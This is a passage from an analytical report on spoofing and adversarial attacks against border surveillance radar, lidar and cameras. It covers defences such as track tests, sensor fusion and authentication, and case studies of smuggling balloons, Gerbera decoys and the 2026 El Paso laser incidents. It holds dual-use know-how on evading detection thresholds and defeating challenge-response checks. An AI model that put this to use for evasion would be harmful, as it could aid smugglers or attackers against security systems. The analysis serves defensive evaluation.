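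In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based person detector on small visible patches combined with faint changes across the whole image. The detector reached average precision of 60.2% and 56.4% against two kinds of patterned clothing, both designed with knowledge of the defence and worn by simulated people. The first figure was 29.7 points above the best earlier defence. Training on patches alone gave little protection against clothing that covers most of the body, so a buyer should ask which changes the supplier trained on.

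*ARMOR* (2026) tested adversarial training for aerial cameras using a printed pattern on a car roof. An undefended detector's confidence score for the car fell to 0.01, while the adversarially trained detector's score stayed at 0.75. In ordinary images with motion blur, however, the adversarially trained detector scored lower than the others, at 0.65, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5 but below the 0.7 that Zhu and colleagues used.

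### Checks on the input and unfamiliar inputs

A defender can place a filter in front of the classifier instead of retraining it. Some filters detect regions with unusually sharp or disorderly texture and blank them out. Others use a generative model, trained on ordinary images, to find regions unlike those it was trained on. Zheng and colleagues compared nine filters on 94 patterns. The filters raised average precision for people from 31% to between 56% and 77%.

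Several of those gains shrank when the attacker knew the filter. An attacker can evade a check for sharp texture by making the pattern smoother. The PAD filter held up well because it relies on a large and complex model, but it took about 30 seconds per image, too slow for a camera that follows a moving person. In physical tests it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them, so it could hide an intruder. Among the generative filters, the one with the best average result was easier for an informed attacker to bypass than one that includes random steps, but the one with random steps had the lowest average of all nine.

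A classifier can also reject an input that is unlike its training data instead of labeling it. This works better against strange inputs than against small crafted changes. In the two-feature example, the altered drone lies between ordinary drones and ordinary birds, where genuine readings also fall. A stricter rule would reject more of these attacks, but also more real targets, such as a new type of drone or a person carrying an unusual load.

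How the software handles rejected readings matters as much as the rule for rejecting them. An adversary can hide by looking unfamiliar if the software discards these readings, or flood the control room with them if it sends them all to an agent. Limiting how many the agent sees saves the agent time but lets some intruders through.

### Certified bounds

A certified defence provides a mathematical guarantee that no change within stated limits can alter the result. The drone in the original example has a certified bound of 0.6 units, because no smaller change in any direction can reach the decision boundary. The guarantee holds even against an adaptive adversary, but it does not cover a change of 0.7 units.

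Calculating such bounds for a neural network is much harder. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences, which require assumptions about the size and number of patches. With one patch, the certified defences achieved average precision of 69 to 71%, while the best uncertified filters reached 86 to 87%. But the attack used in the comparison was not adapted to the filters, and only the certified defences offer any assurance against a better attack. For one of the two certified defences, computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

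Li and colleagues consider certified methods too slow in use and limited to very small changes. Clothing that covers most of a person would exceed the patch size that such methods usually assume. For radar and radio, the guarantee also has to cover the signal that reaches the antenna, because a buyer cannot tell from a bound on spectrogram pixels how strong a transmission or how large a movement the detector can withstand.

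## Detecting deception by comparing sensors and tracks

A more robust classifier is little help if the echo it classifies is forged. Radar and lidar are active sensors that send out energy and measure what comes back, so a defender can also check whether the incoming energy depends on what the sensor sent. Computers authenticate each other similarly through challenge and response, in which one device sends an unpredictable question that only the genuine device can answer. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) explain in *Sampling Race* that sensors cannot copy this procedure directly because they do not know the correct response in advance and the attacker also receives the outgoing signal.

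PyCRA, a challenge-response method from 2015, briefly switches off the sensor's transmitter at a random moment. Genuine echoes then die away, so any signal that remains must come from another source. A longer paper, *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), reports case studies on magnetic encoders, which measure wheel rotation, and on detecting eavesdroppers on RFID tags. It concludes that PyCRA detects attacks accurately and reliably, and that in some cases the sensor can keep working during an attack. These devices work over very short distances, so their detection delays and error rates are a poor guide to those of a radar that covers several kilometres.

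A radar's false warning rate and detection time depend on how often it falls silent to check for forged signals and how much evidence it requires. If a radar makes 1,000 sweeps a second and silences one in 20 at random, it performs 50 checks a second. If noise looks like a leftover signal in one check in a thousand, the radar raises about 4,300 false warnings a day. Requiring three suspicious checks in a row reduces this to about one every 230 days, provided the noise is independent between checks, and the radar still detects a continuous forgery after about 60 milliseconds on average. The radar loses 5% of its measurements to the silences. This calculation doesn't hold if a neighbouring radar uses the same frequency, because its transmissions continue during the silences and can cause many checks in a row to fail.

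Shin and colleagues found a more serious weakness. A digital sensor samples its input at intervals, so an attacker who samples faster can notice that the sensor has gone silent and stop transmitting before it takes its next sample. They built PyCRA's check into a drop counter for medical infusions and bypassed the check completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. They concluded that no robust and general defence against spoofing of active sensors existed at the time. The experiment covered only one short-range device, but their theoretical argument applies to any sensor that samples too slowly.

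The attacker's distance from the radar makes deception harder in one respect. When a radar stops transmitting, echoes from 3 km away keep arriving for 20 microseconds. A forger at 3 km detects the silence after 10 microseconds, and the last forged signal takes another 10 to reach the radar. Even if the forger reacts instantly, the forged signal therefore stops when an echo from 3 km would. An echo from 2.7 km would stop after 18 microseconds, so the signal for a phantom meant to appear there lasts at least 2 microseconds too long. A radar that examines its input microsecond by microsecond could detect this, but one that measures only the total over a whole sweep probably could not.

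Pausing the radar's transmissions does not expose a device that re-sends the radar's own signal, because the device then has nothing to send. Randomised waveforms, which act as a continuous challenge, also fail to expose it. Nonaka and colleagues mention a lidar defence that adds a fingerprint from an encryption algorithm to the emitted light, but a relay could return that fingerprint too. Decoys also pass all these tests.

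### Testing a reading against its track

A false echo that passes the sensor's own checks still has to fit into a track. Tracking software uses an object's past motion to predict its next position, then compares the prediction with the new measurement. The difference is called the innovation:

innovation = measured position − predicted position

An innovation of 5 m is suspicious from a precise sensor and ordinary from a crude one, so the software divides by the expected variance, which covers uncertainty in both the measurement and the prediction. If the errors on two axes are independent and have the same variance, the test is:

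d² = (east innovation² + north innovation²) / variance

Suppose the variance is 4 m² on each axis, so a typical error is 2 m. A reading that jumps 3 m east and 4 m north gives d² = (9 + 16) / 4 = 6.25. For a genuine target with normally distributed errors, d² exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the jump fails a test at that threshold. A drift of 1 m gives d² = 1 / 4 = 0.25 and passes.

A 5% threshold is too strict for an alarm because, with one reading a second, a genuine target would fail about three times a minute. Raising the threshold to 13.8 reduces the failures to one reading in a thousand, but increases the largest jump that passes from 4.9 m to 7.4 m. This trade-off is harder with drones because they can turn sharply, and a tracker that can follow them has to allow for larger prediction errors. With a variance of 100 m², even the 5% threshold permits jumps of up to 24 m.

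### Adding up small errors

An adversary who knows about this test will move the false position a little at a time. The defender can add up the innovations from successive readings, because random errors mostly cancel while a steady push accumulates. Suppose each reading is pushed 1 m east of the prediction. After 25 readings the pushes add up to 25 m, and the variance of 25 independent errors is 25 × 4 = 100 m². The test on the total gives 25² / 100 = 6.25, the same as for the single large jump.

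Nobody knows when a drift will begin, so engineers often use a running total called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For drift to the east, it is:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + innovation − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.5 m, ordinary errors tend to bring the sum back towards zero, while a 1 m push raises it by an average of 0.5 m per reading. By a standard approximation, an alarm level of 10 m detects the push after about 17 readings but produces a false alarm about once every 140 readings. Doubling the level to 20 m lengthens the delay to about 37 readings and the interval between false alarms to about 2,100. At one reading a second, each track would still produce a false alarm about every 35 minutes, so an alarm is better used to request another look than to send a patrol.

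An adaptive adversary can keep each push below the allowance. A push of 0.4 m per reading does not build up in the sum, but at one reading a second it could move a track 240 m in ten minutes. The tracker may also treat the pushes as a change in the target's speed, in which case its predictions drift too and the innovations shrink towards zero. A cumulative test is therefore more reliable when it compares the track with something the adversary has not altered, such as another sensor's track or the known edge of a river.

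### Drift, ghost and mirror attacks

*SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025) compares how two drone trackers respond to false radar detections. Its drift attack moves the reported position steadily away from the true one. Its ghost attack adds detections where there is no drone. Its mirror attack reflects a real drone's position across a line, so the false path is as smooth as the real one.

The trackers differ in how they handle several readings near a prediction. Global nearest neighbour assigns each track a single reading, using the combination of assignments with the smallest total mismatch. Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) averages the readings, weighting each by how likely it is to belong to the track. For example, a real echo might appear 1 m west of the prediction and a false one 2 m east, with the same 4 m² variance as before. For a single track, nearest neighbour uses only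 the real echo. JPDA gives the real and false echoes weights of about 59% and 41%, which puts the combined reading 0.2 m east of the prediction, on the opposite side from the real echo. But if the forger moves the false echo to within half a metre of the prediction, nearest neighbour uses only the false echo, while JPDA still gives the real one some weight.

| Attack | Nearest neighbour, error | JPDA, error |
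|---|---|---|
| Drift | 77.10 m | 66.10 m |
| Ghost | 66.25 m | 77.05 m |
| Mirror | 72.10 m | 75.38 m |

Le and Le recommend the nearest-neighbour tracker where deception is likely and JPDA where it is rare. Their results support using the nearest-neighbour tracker against ghosts, but JPDA did better against drift. An adversary who knows which tracker is in use could choose the attack that works best against it. The choice of tracker then hardly matters, because the two trackers' worst errors are 77.10 m and 77.05 m.

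These figures are weak evidence about a real radar. The paper describes a radar dataset from Hampton University, but Le and Le simulated the flights in the experiment, with three moving objects and one stationary one. They also inserted the false detections in software, so the study does not show whether a transmitter could produce them. The results table does not give the trackers' errors without an attack. Tracks became confused even without one when objects flew close together, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the attacks. The table also omits the variation between runs, which might be larger than the differences between trackers. Its overall average of 76.24 m is wrong, because the six results average 72.3 m.

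### Requiring sensors to agree

Han and colleagues list cross-checking different types of sensor as one defence for radio sensing. The benefit depends on whether both sensors must agree to raise the alarm or either can raise it alone. Suppose a radar and a camera each detect 90% of crossings and raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless events, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, the system detects 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of crossings and raises false alarms on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmless events. If either is enough, it detects 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% of crossings but raises false alarms on 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% of harmless events.

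The comparison changes if an adversary can fully deceive one sensor. The last two columns below show how often the system raises an alarm in that case, and the last row adds a third sensor with the same error rates.

| Rule | Crossings detected | False alarms | Alarm for a phantom on one sensor | Alarm for an intruder hidden from one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.25% | 5% | 0% |
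| Either is enough | 99% | 9.75% | 100% | 90% |
| Two of three must agree | 97.2% | 0.73% | 9.75% | 81% |

Requiring two sensors to agree before raising an alarm makes it much harder to create phantom targets or flood the system with false alarms, but an intruder then has to hide from only one sensor. Accepting an alarm from either sensor makes hiding harder and flooding easier. Requiring agreement from two out of three sensors is a good compromise if the agency can afford a third, although an adversary who can deceive two of them can defeat it.

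The system can also record disagreements instead of discarding them. They are too common to treat each one as an attack, since the radar and camera in the example would disagree in about 950 of every 10,000 harmless events. A change in the rate of disagreement is more informative. If a camera usually confirms half of a radar's alarms but one night confirms only a tenth, an engineer should check both sensors and the weather.

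Some systems combine measured positions instead of yes-or-no answers. In Zhang, Luo and colleagues' model of this step, an attacker's error survives only if it dominates the combined estimate. This can be easy for an attacker who controls the more precise sensor, because fusion software usually gives that sensor more weight. Suppose one radar has an error variance of 1 m² and another has 9 m². The standard weighting gives the first radar 90% of the weight, so a forger who shifts its reading by 10 m shifts the combined estimate by 9 m. Comparing the two readings before averaging them would expose the shift, because the squared difference divided by the sum of their variances is 100 / (1 + 9) = 10, well above 3.84, the 5% threshold for one axis.

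### When sensors fail together

The percentages in the table assume independent errors, but real sensors share causes of failure, such as bad weather. Suppose fog covers the border 10% of the time and reduces both sensors' detection to 50%, while in clear weather each detects 94.4% of crossings. Each sensor still averages 90%, but if either can raise the alarm, the system now misses 2.8% of crossings instead of 1%. An adversary who waits for fog has a 25% chance of crossing undetected.

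False alarms can share a cause too. If one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from an event that triggers both, such as a passing cow, the false alarm rate when both must agree rises from 0.25% to about 0.7%. Two different sensors can therefore provide less confirmation than one would expect from their separate test results. A supplier should measure how often the sensors fail on the same event, as well as how often each fails.

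The failure of a shared power supply or network link can cut off both sensors, whatever the rule for combining them. If the link works 99% of the time, the 99% detection rate in the example falls to about 98%, and an adversary who cuts the link reduces it to zero. An adversary who controls the link could do more damage by altering both data streams so that they agree. Separate routes help only if they don't pass through the same unprotected cabinet.

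A tower's design can also make its sensors dependent. If the camera looks only where the radar directs it, it never sees a person the radar has missed, including an intruder who hides from the radar. Letting either sensor raise the alarm then detects at most 90% of crossings, not 99%, because the camera adds no detections. The camera is still a good check on phantoms, but if it takes ten seconds to turn and examine a target, it can check only six a minute, and a steady supply of phantoms could keep it away from a real walker. Reserving part of the camera's time for its own unpredictable searches would restore some independence, as would adding a second camera with a fixed, wide view.

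An attacker may be able to deceive several physically separate sensors at once. Shrestha, Saxena and colleagues (2015), in *Sensor-based Proximity Detection in the Face of Active Adversaries*, showed that an attacker could control the readings of several acoustic and environmental sensors at the same time. They studied systems that decide whether two devices are close together by comparing their surroundings, which are much easier to manipulate than radars and cameras spread across a valley. Nonaka and colleagues also cite two studies that attacked sensor fusion directly. A fair test must therefore let the adversary target more than one sensor.

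### An inertial check for mobile robots

A robot that patrols a border can also check its lidar against measurements of its own movement. Such robots often find their position by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones while building a map, a method called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). False points can disrupt the matching, so the robot misjudges where it is. Anything it detects then appears in the wrong place on the control room's map.

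*D-SLAMSpoof* presents an attack of this kind and a defence called ISD-SLAM. The attack moves a false wall towards and away from the robot. In simulation, it caused a position error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. It worked best when the wall moved almost as far between scans as the matching software would accept, and halving that limit halved the most damaging speed. This is similar to keeping each jump in a false track just below a tracker's threshold.

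ISD-SLAM compares the motion estimated from lidar with the motion measured by inertial sensors or wheel rotation, which a false wall cannot affect. It combines the difference in direction and the difference in speed into one number:

D = direction weight × direction error + speed weight × speed error

If D exceeds a threshold, the software discards the lidar position and continues from the inertial measurements. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one, assuming the robot kept a constant velocity across the gap.

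In two simulated validation runs, 96% of the software's warnings were correct (precision), and it detected 97% of the spoofing errors (recall). The researchers tested the defence only in simulation, but they tested the attack on real equipment indoors, where it succeeded in nearly 100% of runs. Those runs were not fully independent, because the researchers processed each recording 100 times with different random settings.

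The precision would be much lower where attacks are rare, because of the base-rate problem. If half the readings in a test were under attack, a precision of 96% and a recall of 97% would imply a false-warning rate of about 4% on normal readings. At that rate, if only one reading in a thousand were under attack, about 2% of warnings would be correct. Choosing the weights for an unfamiliar route is also difficult, as the paper acknowledges. A border robot that patrols the same track every day would partly avoid this problem.

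Inertial navigation is also only a temporary substitute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 18 m after one minute and 72 m after two. Wheel sensors slow this growth, but wheels slip on sand and mud. A long attack could leave the robot lost even if the robot detected it at once. The paper's results are for abrupt errors, and an attacker who shifted the position gradually might stay below the threshold. A fixed tower avoids this problem because it can store its surveyed position and treat any apparent movement as a fault.

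### Authenticating data in transit

All these comparisons depend on the readings reaching the control room unchanged. An adversary with access to the network could alter a track or replay a recording of a quiet night without going near a sensor. Encryption hides the contents of a message, but some forms do not prevent changes to it, so the system also needs authentication.

A message authentication code is a common way to detect forged readings. The sensor and the control room share a secret key, which the sensor uses to calculate a short tag from each reading. The control room repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the tags differ. With a 128-bit tag, a forger without the key has one chance in 2^128 of guessing correctly. Each sensor should have its own key, so that a thief who opens one remote cabinet cannot imitate the whole network. Digital signatures add protection because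 the control room holds only a public key, which cannot be used to forge readings.

The tag should cover the sensor's identity, a message number, the time of measurement and the reading itself. Without the message number, an adversary could replay an old message with a valid tag. Tracking depends on the measurement time. If software treats a two-second-old reading as current, a drone flying at 20 m per second appears 40 m from its true position, which could make two uncompromised sensors seem to disagree. Sensors also need to send regular authenticated messages when they detect nothing, so that the control room can tell whether the area is quiet or the link is blocked.

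Authentication proves which sensor sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the reading is true. If a radar registers a forged echo, it will attach a valid authentication tag to the resulting false target.

Malicious software inside the sensor causes the same problem. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, a paper on remotely activated lidar malware, points out that earlier lidar attacks all assumed an adversary outside the device. Malware could change the point cloud before the sensor calculates the tag, and the control room would accept the result. Checking the sensor's software each time it starts, and accepting only updates signed by the manufacturer, reduces this risk but does not help if the malware was present when the manufacturer signed the software. A separate sensor from another supplier could still reveal the false points, unless it contains the same compromised component.

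## Balloons, decoys and mistaken identity in border drone defence, 2025 to 2026

Authentication does not help against a balloon or a decoy, because the echo is genuine and someone still has to identify the object. The best-documented problems in border drone defence in 2025 and 2026 came from real objects. Some belonged to smugglers, some were military decoys, and one was the US border agency's own drone.

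### Smugglers' balloons over Lithuania

Smugglers in Belarus hang cigarettes under weather balloons and let the wind carry them into Lithuania, where accomplices use GPS trackers and SIM cards to find the cargo. According to PISM's *Lithuania Declares State of Emergency Due to Belarus' Actions* (2025), a brief from a Polish research institute, the balloons carry up to 40 kg, usually at a height of 3 to 5 km. Smugglers prefer them to drones because Belarus bans private drone ownership.

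Late on 21 October 2025, the Lithuanian armed forces recorded several hundred signals that "could have been" smuggling balloons, according to the Government of Lithuania's *Lithuania Takes Strict Action Against Smuggling by Unmanned Means from Belarus*. The authorities closed the airspace over Vilnius until 6:30 the next morning, affecting about 30 flights and more than 4,000 passengers. Radar detected as many as 66 balloons on a later night that month, according to TWZ's *Lithuania Will Shoot Down Balloons Crossing Border From Belarus* (2025). Vilnius Airport had closed four times in the week before, with more than 170 flights cancelled, diverted or delayed.

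Lithuania had counted 613 balloon incursions in 2025 by 9 December, when the government declared a nationwide emergency. *Belarusian balloons prompt emergency situation in Lithuania*, from the Polish institute OSW, adds that they had affected 320 flights and 47,000 passengers. The annual count is hard to reconcile with several hundred signals in a single October night. Either it treats some groups of balloons as one incursion, or many of the October signals were not balloons.

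PISM also calls the balloons "impossible to detect by radar", which the radar sightings in October contradict. "Hard to detect reliably" would fit the evidence better. Radar energy mostly passes through a rubber balloon and the gas inside it, so the echo comes mainly from the cargo. Many air-surveillance radars also filter out slow targets, to keep birds and rain off the screen. Suppose a radar discards anything that moves towards or away from it at less than 5 m per second. A balloon drifting at 15 m per second, at 80 degrees to the radar's line of sight, has a speed along that line of only

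15 × cos 80° = 2.6 m per second.

The radar therefore drops the balloon until the angle changes, even though it may be tracking dozens of others.

In its October statement the government treated the balloons as a criminal matter. Police had detained more than 100 people for aerial smuggling that year, and courts had convicted 20 of them. Within a week the prime minister spoke of a "hybrid attack", meaning hostile action short of war. OSW also believes that Belarus is deliberately escalating. The Belarusian foreign minister replied that Lithuania was exaggerating to get border money from Brussels. TWZ allows that Belarus may instead be knowingly ignoring the smuggling.

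The arrests are good evidence of smuggling, but they don't show whether Belarusian officials encouraged it, and radar data can't either. Nobody has produced evidence that the smugglers wanted the balloons to pass for something else, so these were not decoys, though they repeatedly closed an airport. Russia does use balloons as decoys in Ukraine, according to TWZ, to distract air defences and learn how they respond.

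### Gerberas, built to pass for attack drones

The Gerbera is a cheap Russian drone made largely of foam and plywood. It has the triangular wing and rear propeller of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, and Russia launches the two together so that Ukrainian crews waste missiles and attention on the cheaper one. The deception works on people as well as software because the two drones look alike in a poor night-time image. Some Gerberas carry a camera or a small explosive charge, so a crew that correctly recognises one still can't assume it is harmless.

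Foam and plywood reflect little radar energy, so a decoy's builder can add a reflector such as a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar energy and sends it back towards its source. The stronger echo is a real reflection, but it may be too steady to pass for an ordinary aircraft's. An aircraft's echo flickers as the aircraft turns, because reflections from its different parts add up or cancel, while a good reflector's echo stays about equally strong over a wide range of angles. Air forces rarely publish measurements of these echoes, so outsiders can't check how closely a Gerbera resembles a Shahed on radar.

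Gerberas have also entered Lithuania, where their purpose is less clear. IntelliNews' *Lithuania plans AI-based air defence network after drone incursions* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones have crossed the country too, on their way to targets in Russia. Some of the intruding drones crashed, while others disappeared from radar and were never found. Russia may be sending Gerberas over Lithuania to test its defences, or Ukrainian jamming may be diverting them. Polish officials, by contrast, said publicly that the 19 Russian drones they counted over Poland in September 2025 had not strayed, and that Russia was testing Poland's responses.

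Lithuania, which flew drones in a military exercise in June 2026, now wants software that combines data from radars, surveillance cameras and mobile phones. More sensors would help find drones that radar loses, but they would help less with telling a Gerbera from a Shahed unless some of them can detect the difference.

### A laser and a party balloon at El Paso

In early February 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a high-energy laser, borrowed from the military, near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso's airport in Texas. The target is still in dispute. According to Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an unnamed US official told NPR that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone that now appeared to be a party balloon made of Mylar, a metal-coated plastic film. Two sources told ABC News (2026) that an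 object had been shot down, but only one of them called it a balloon.

Other reports differ on the number of targets and on whether the laser hit any. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported four balloons. A congressional aide told Reuters, in a story in The Jerusalem Post (2026), that CBP had reportedly taken down four suspected cartel drones, which may be the same four objects. But the Associated Press's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that the first firing did not hit a target.

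Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a cartel drone and announced that "the threat has been neutralized". Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, responded that Congress had heard a different account. The best public evidence is a letter Senator Maria Cantwell wrote after a classified briefing, in which she concluded that the firings did not appear to have countered specific drone threats (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Cantwell is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, and her letter doesn't mention a balloon. In June, New Mexico congressman Gabe Vasquez was still asking for an official report (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

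The balloon led to the airport's closure only indirectly. According to several unnamed sources, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted because CBP had used the laser without coordinating with it, and the beam might endanger aircraft. Late on 10 February the FAA ordered the airspace closed for ten days, but reopened it after about eight hours. Medical flights had to divert to an airport 45 miles (72 km) away and, according to a later DroneXL article (2026), airlines cancelled 14 flights.

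It is also uncertain whether anyone mistook the balloon for a drone. A reporter interviewed by Texas Standard did not know for sure but guessed that the operators recognised it, because the laser's optics are very good. The Army has said that adversaries sometimes use Mylar balloons as decoys, so a crew might fire at one knowingly. No public evidence shows that anyone released this balloon to draw fire, and it may have drifted away from a birthday party.

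About two weeks later, the military used the same type of laser to destroy a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles from El Paso. DroneXL dates this to Thursday 26 February, but sources told Insurance Journal (2026) that the FAA learned of it on the Wednesday, after it had happened. The agencies' joint statement called the aircraft "seemingly threatening". One official said this happened because CBP's drone operators had not told the laser unit about the launch, and Cantwell's letter gives the same cause. Congressional aides said the drone cost about $30 million.

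Nobody deceived the sensors at Fort Hancock, which correctly located a real drone. The crew needed to know who was flying it but did not, and a better radar would only have located the drone more precisely.

### How to tell real objects apart

A metal-coated balloon is an unusually good radar target. A metal sphere reflects about as much energy as its outline would suggest, so a balloon 45 cm across has a reflecting area of

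π × 0.225² ≈ 0.16 m².

A small plastic quadcopter might have 0.01 m². The balloon's echo is then 16 times stronger, and because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, the radar can detect the balloon twice as far away. Party balloons are flatter than spheres, which makes their echoes vary as they turn. Echo strength alone is therefore a poor guide, and the system needs other evidence:

| Evidence | Mylar balloon | Small quadcopter | Gerbera |
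|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Drifts with the wind | Can hover, turn and return | Steady powered flight |
| Micro-Doppler | No rotors | Several rotors | One propeller |
| Thermal image | No heat source | Warm motors and battery | Warm engine |

Motion can be tested against the wind in the same way as a reading against its track. Suppose the wind blows east at 8 m per second, and the wind estimate and the radar's velocity measurement have a combined variance of 2.5 on each axis. A target moving east at 8.5 m per second and south at 1.5 gives

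d² = (0.5² + 1.5²) / 2.5 = 1.0,

well below the 5% threshold of 5.99, so it may be a balloon. A hovering drone differs from the wind by 8 m per second and gives 64 / 2.5 = 25.6, so it can't be drifting. On a calm night with a wind of 2 m per second, however, the hovering drone gives only 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 and passes for a balloon.

A pilot who knows about the test could make a drone pass for a balloon by flying it downwind at the speed of the wind. The drone could then go only where the wind took it, which is of little use for watching a patrol. Sooner or later it has to stop, turn or fly home, so a crew with time to wait has a better chance of telling it from a balloon.

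Micro-Doppler distinguishes a quadcopter from a balloon at short range by detecting its rotors, but rotors reflect much less energy than the drone's body. If their echo is 100 times weaker, a radar that detects the drone at 5 km detects the rotors only within 5 / 100^(1/4), or about 1.6 km. Farther away, a missing rotor signal doesn't prove that the target is a balloon. Detecting a propeller doesn't distinguish a Gerbera from a Shahed, because both have one. The blade-pass rate might distinguish them if their engines turn at different speeds.

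A camera is the most direct check, but its resolution is limited. If each pixel covers 10 cm at 2 km, a balloon and a quadcopter, each 45 cm wide, both appear as spots four or five pixels across. A thermal camera may show the drone's warm motors, while shiny Mylar tends to reflect the cold sky. Software can also use the radar's range measurement to calculate an object's true size from its apparent size, which exposes a decoy built to a smaller scale. Each of these checks can fail or be attacked. In office trials, for example, crafted radio signals made RF detectors miss a drone. Agreement between checks is therefore stronger evidence than a high score from one.

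### When the response is a weapon

An agent who drives out to a false alarm loses an hour. A weapon crew can't take back a shot, so it needs stronger evidence. Let C be the cost of shooting the wrong object, B the cost of letting a hostile drone go, and p the probability that the target is hostile. Firing makes sense only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C).

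If firing by mistake is ten times as bad as letting a real threat through, the crew should be at least 10/11, or 91%, sure that the target is a threat before firing. The threshold falls to 1/11, or 9%, if letting a threat through is ten times as bad as firing by mistake. A city under attack by Shaheds is closer to the second case, which is why Gerbera decoys work. Crews there may be right to fire at something that is probably a decoy.

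The US border is closer to the first. Experts cited in KEDT's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026) say that cartels there mainly use drones to watch for patrols, with no known armed use inside the United States. Letting such a drone fly for another minute does little harm, while shooting down a friendly aircraft or hitting an airliner beyond the target could do serious harm.

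Balloons also reduce the chance that a target that passes a check is hostile. Suppose half of all alarms come from hostile drones, and a camera check accepts 95% of hostile drones and 5% of everything else. A target that passes is 95% likely to be hostile, which clears the 91% threshold. If someone releases enough balloons that only one alarm in ten is hostile, the figure falls to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 68%. A second, independent check with the same error rates would raise it to about 98%, but running both takes longer and rejects almost 10% of hostile drones.

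CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* gives the manufacturer's figure of about $3 per laser shot, so balloons will not exhaust the ammunition as they might exhaust a stock of missiles. But balloons can still take up the crew's time, and the authorities may close an airport in response, as they did in El Paso and Vilnius.

In April 2026 the FAA and the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) completed a safety assessment of the laser and found no undue risk to passenger aircraft. The FAA's announcement (2026) doesn't cover how crews identify a target or how often they misidentify one.

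### Remote ID and what a signature adds

Most drones in the United States must broadcast Remote ID, a short radio message sent about once a second. It contains an identifier, the drone's position, height and speed, the time, and the location of the operator or the take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive it, which helps police find a careless hobbyist.

The US rules don't require the drone to sign this message, so the broadcast is weak evidence of who sent it. A smuggler could copy the identifier of a farmer's drone. A small transmitter on the ground could announce ten drones that don't exist, and any system that trusted the messages would treat them as real. A missing broadcast is also weak evidence of what an object is, because a hostile pilot can switch the broadcast off, a balloon has none, and a border agency has good reason not to tell smugglers where its own drones are.

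A digital signature, which receivers could check against a register of drones' public keys, would stop simple forgery. Like a sensor's authentication tag, it has to cover the time and position. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, but the shortest Remote ID messages hold 25, so the drone must split the signature across several messages. A receiver that misses one has to wait for the next set.

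Even a valid signature doesn't prove that the message came from the object on the radar, or that the drone's satellite receiver had its position right. A defender can check the position independently by comparing arrival times at several receivers. Suppose a drone claims to be 1 km from one receiver and 2.5 km from another. Its message should reach the second one later by

1,500 m / 300,000,000 m per second = 5 microseconds.

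If the gap is only 2 microseconds, the transmitter is somewhere else. The receivers' clocks must be well synchronised, because an error of 0.1 microseconds corresponds to 30 m. Two receivers narrow the transmitter's position to a curve, and additional receivers can pinpoint it. The system should then compare that position with the radar track, because a signed drone and an intruder may be flying in the same valley.

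A government can fit its own aircraft with coded transponders, a form of challenge and response in which the device holds a secret key and replies only to an encrypted signal from the ground. A correct reply is a good reason to hold fire. A missing reply leaves the aircraft unidentified but doesn't show that it is hostile, since transponders break and crews forget to load the right code. At Fort Hancock, a phone call before take-off might have been enough to identify the aircraft.

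New flight restrictions should leave fewer harmless drones to identify. Gallegos (2026) reports in *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions* that in October 2026 the US government restricted drone activity below 400 feet (122 m) within 1.15 miles (1.85 km) of the Mexican border. A drone in that strip is now more likely to be flying unlawfully, but balloons can still drift in, and the government's own drones presumably still fly there.

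### The laser results of August 2026

DVIDS's *Joint Task Force* (2026), a late-August press release from the force that guards the southern border, states that troops used a laser to bring down three hostile drones on the nights of 25 and 26 August. Less than two weeks later, officials told CBS News that the laser had downed 11 drones in ten days and that drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley had fallen by roughly 75%.

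These are the military's own claims, and the 75% figure is hard to assess. The officer who described the drop would not disclose how many drones his unit sees each day. He and other officials conceded that cartels might have moved to other routes. Troops also see the same drones repeatedly, so the loss of a few busy ones could sharply reduce sightings. Switching to drones that are harder to detect, such as those controlled through optical fibre, would also reduce sightings without reducing flights.

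The claims include even less information about mistaken targets. According to the press release, the force judged the three drones hostile because they were supporting activities that threatened US personnel. It doesn't say how the troops established this, or whether anyone recovered the wreckage. CBS News' *U.S. military uses laser to shoot down 3 cartel drones* (2026) reports that a spokesperson, citing operational security, declined to tell the outlet even which side of the border the drones were on. Operational security may justify withholding locations, but a count of wrongly engaged targets would reveal much less to a smuggler.

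Eleven downings are also too few to show that mistakes are rare. If one shot in five hit the wrong object, a run of 11 correct ones would still happen about 9% of the time (0.8^11). To rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the military would need about 59 consecutive correct downings, each confirmed from wreckage or clear images. CBS News describes the August downings as the laser's debut, which leaves out the CBP drone destroyed in February. With that drone included, the record is at least one mistake in 12.

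## How to test robustness before deployment

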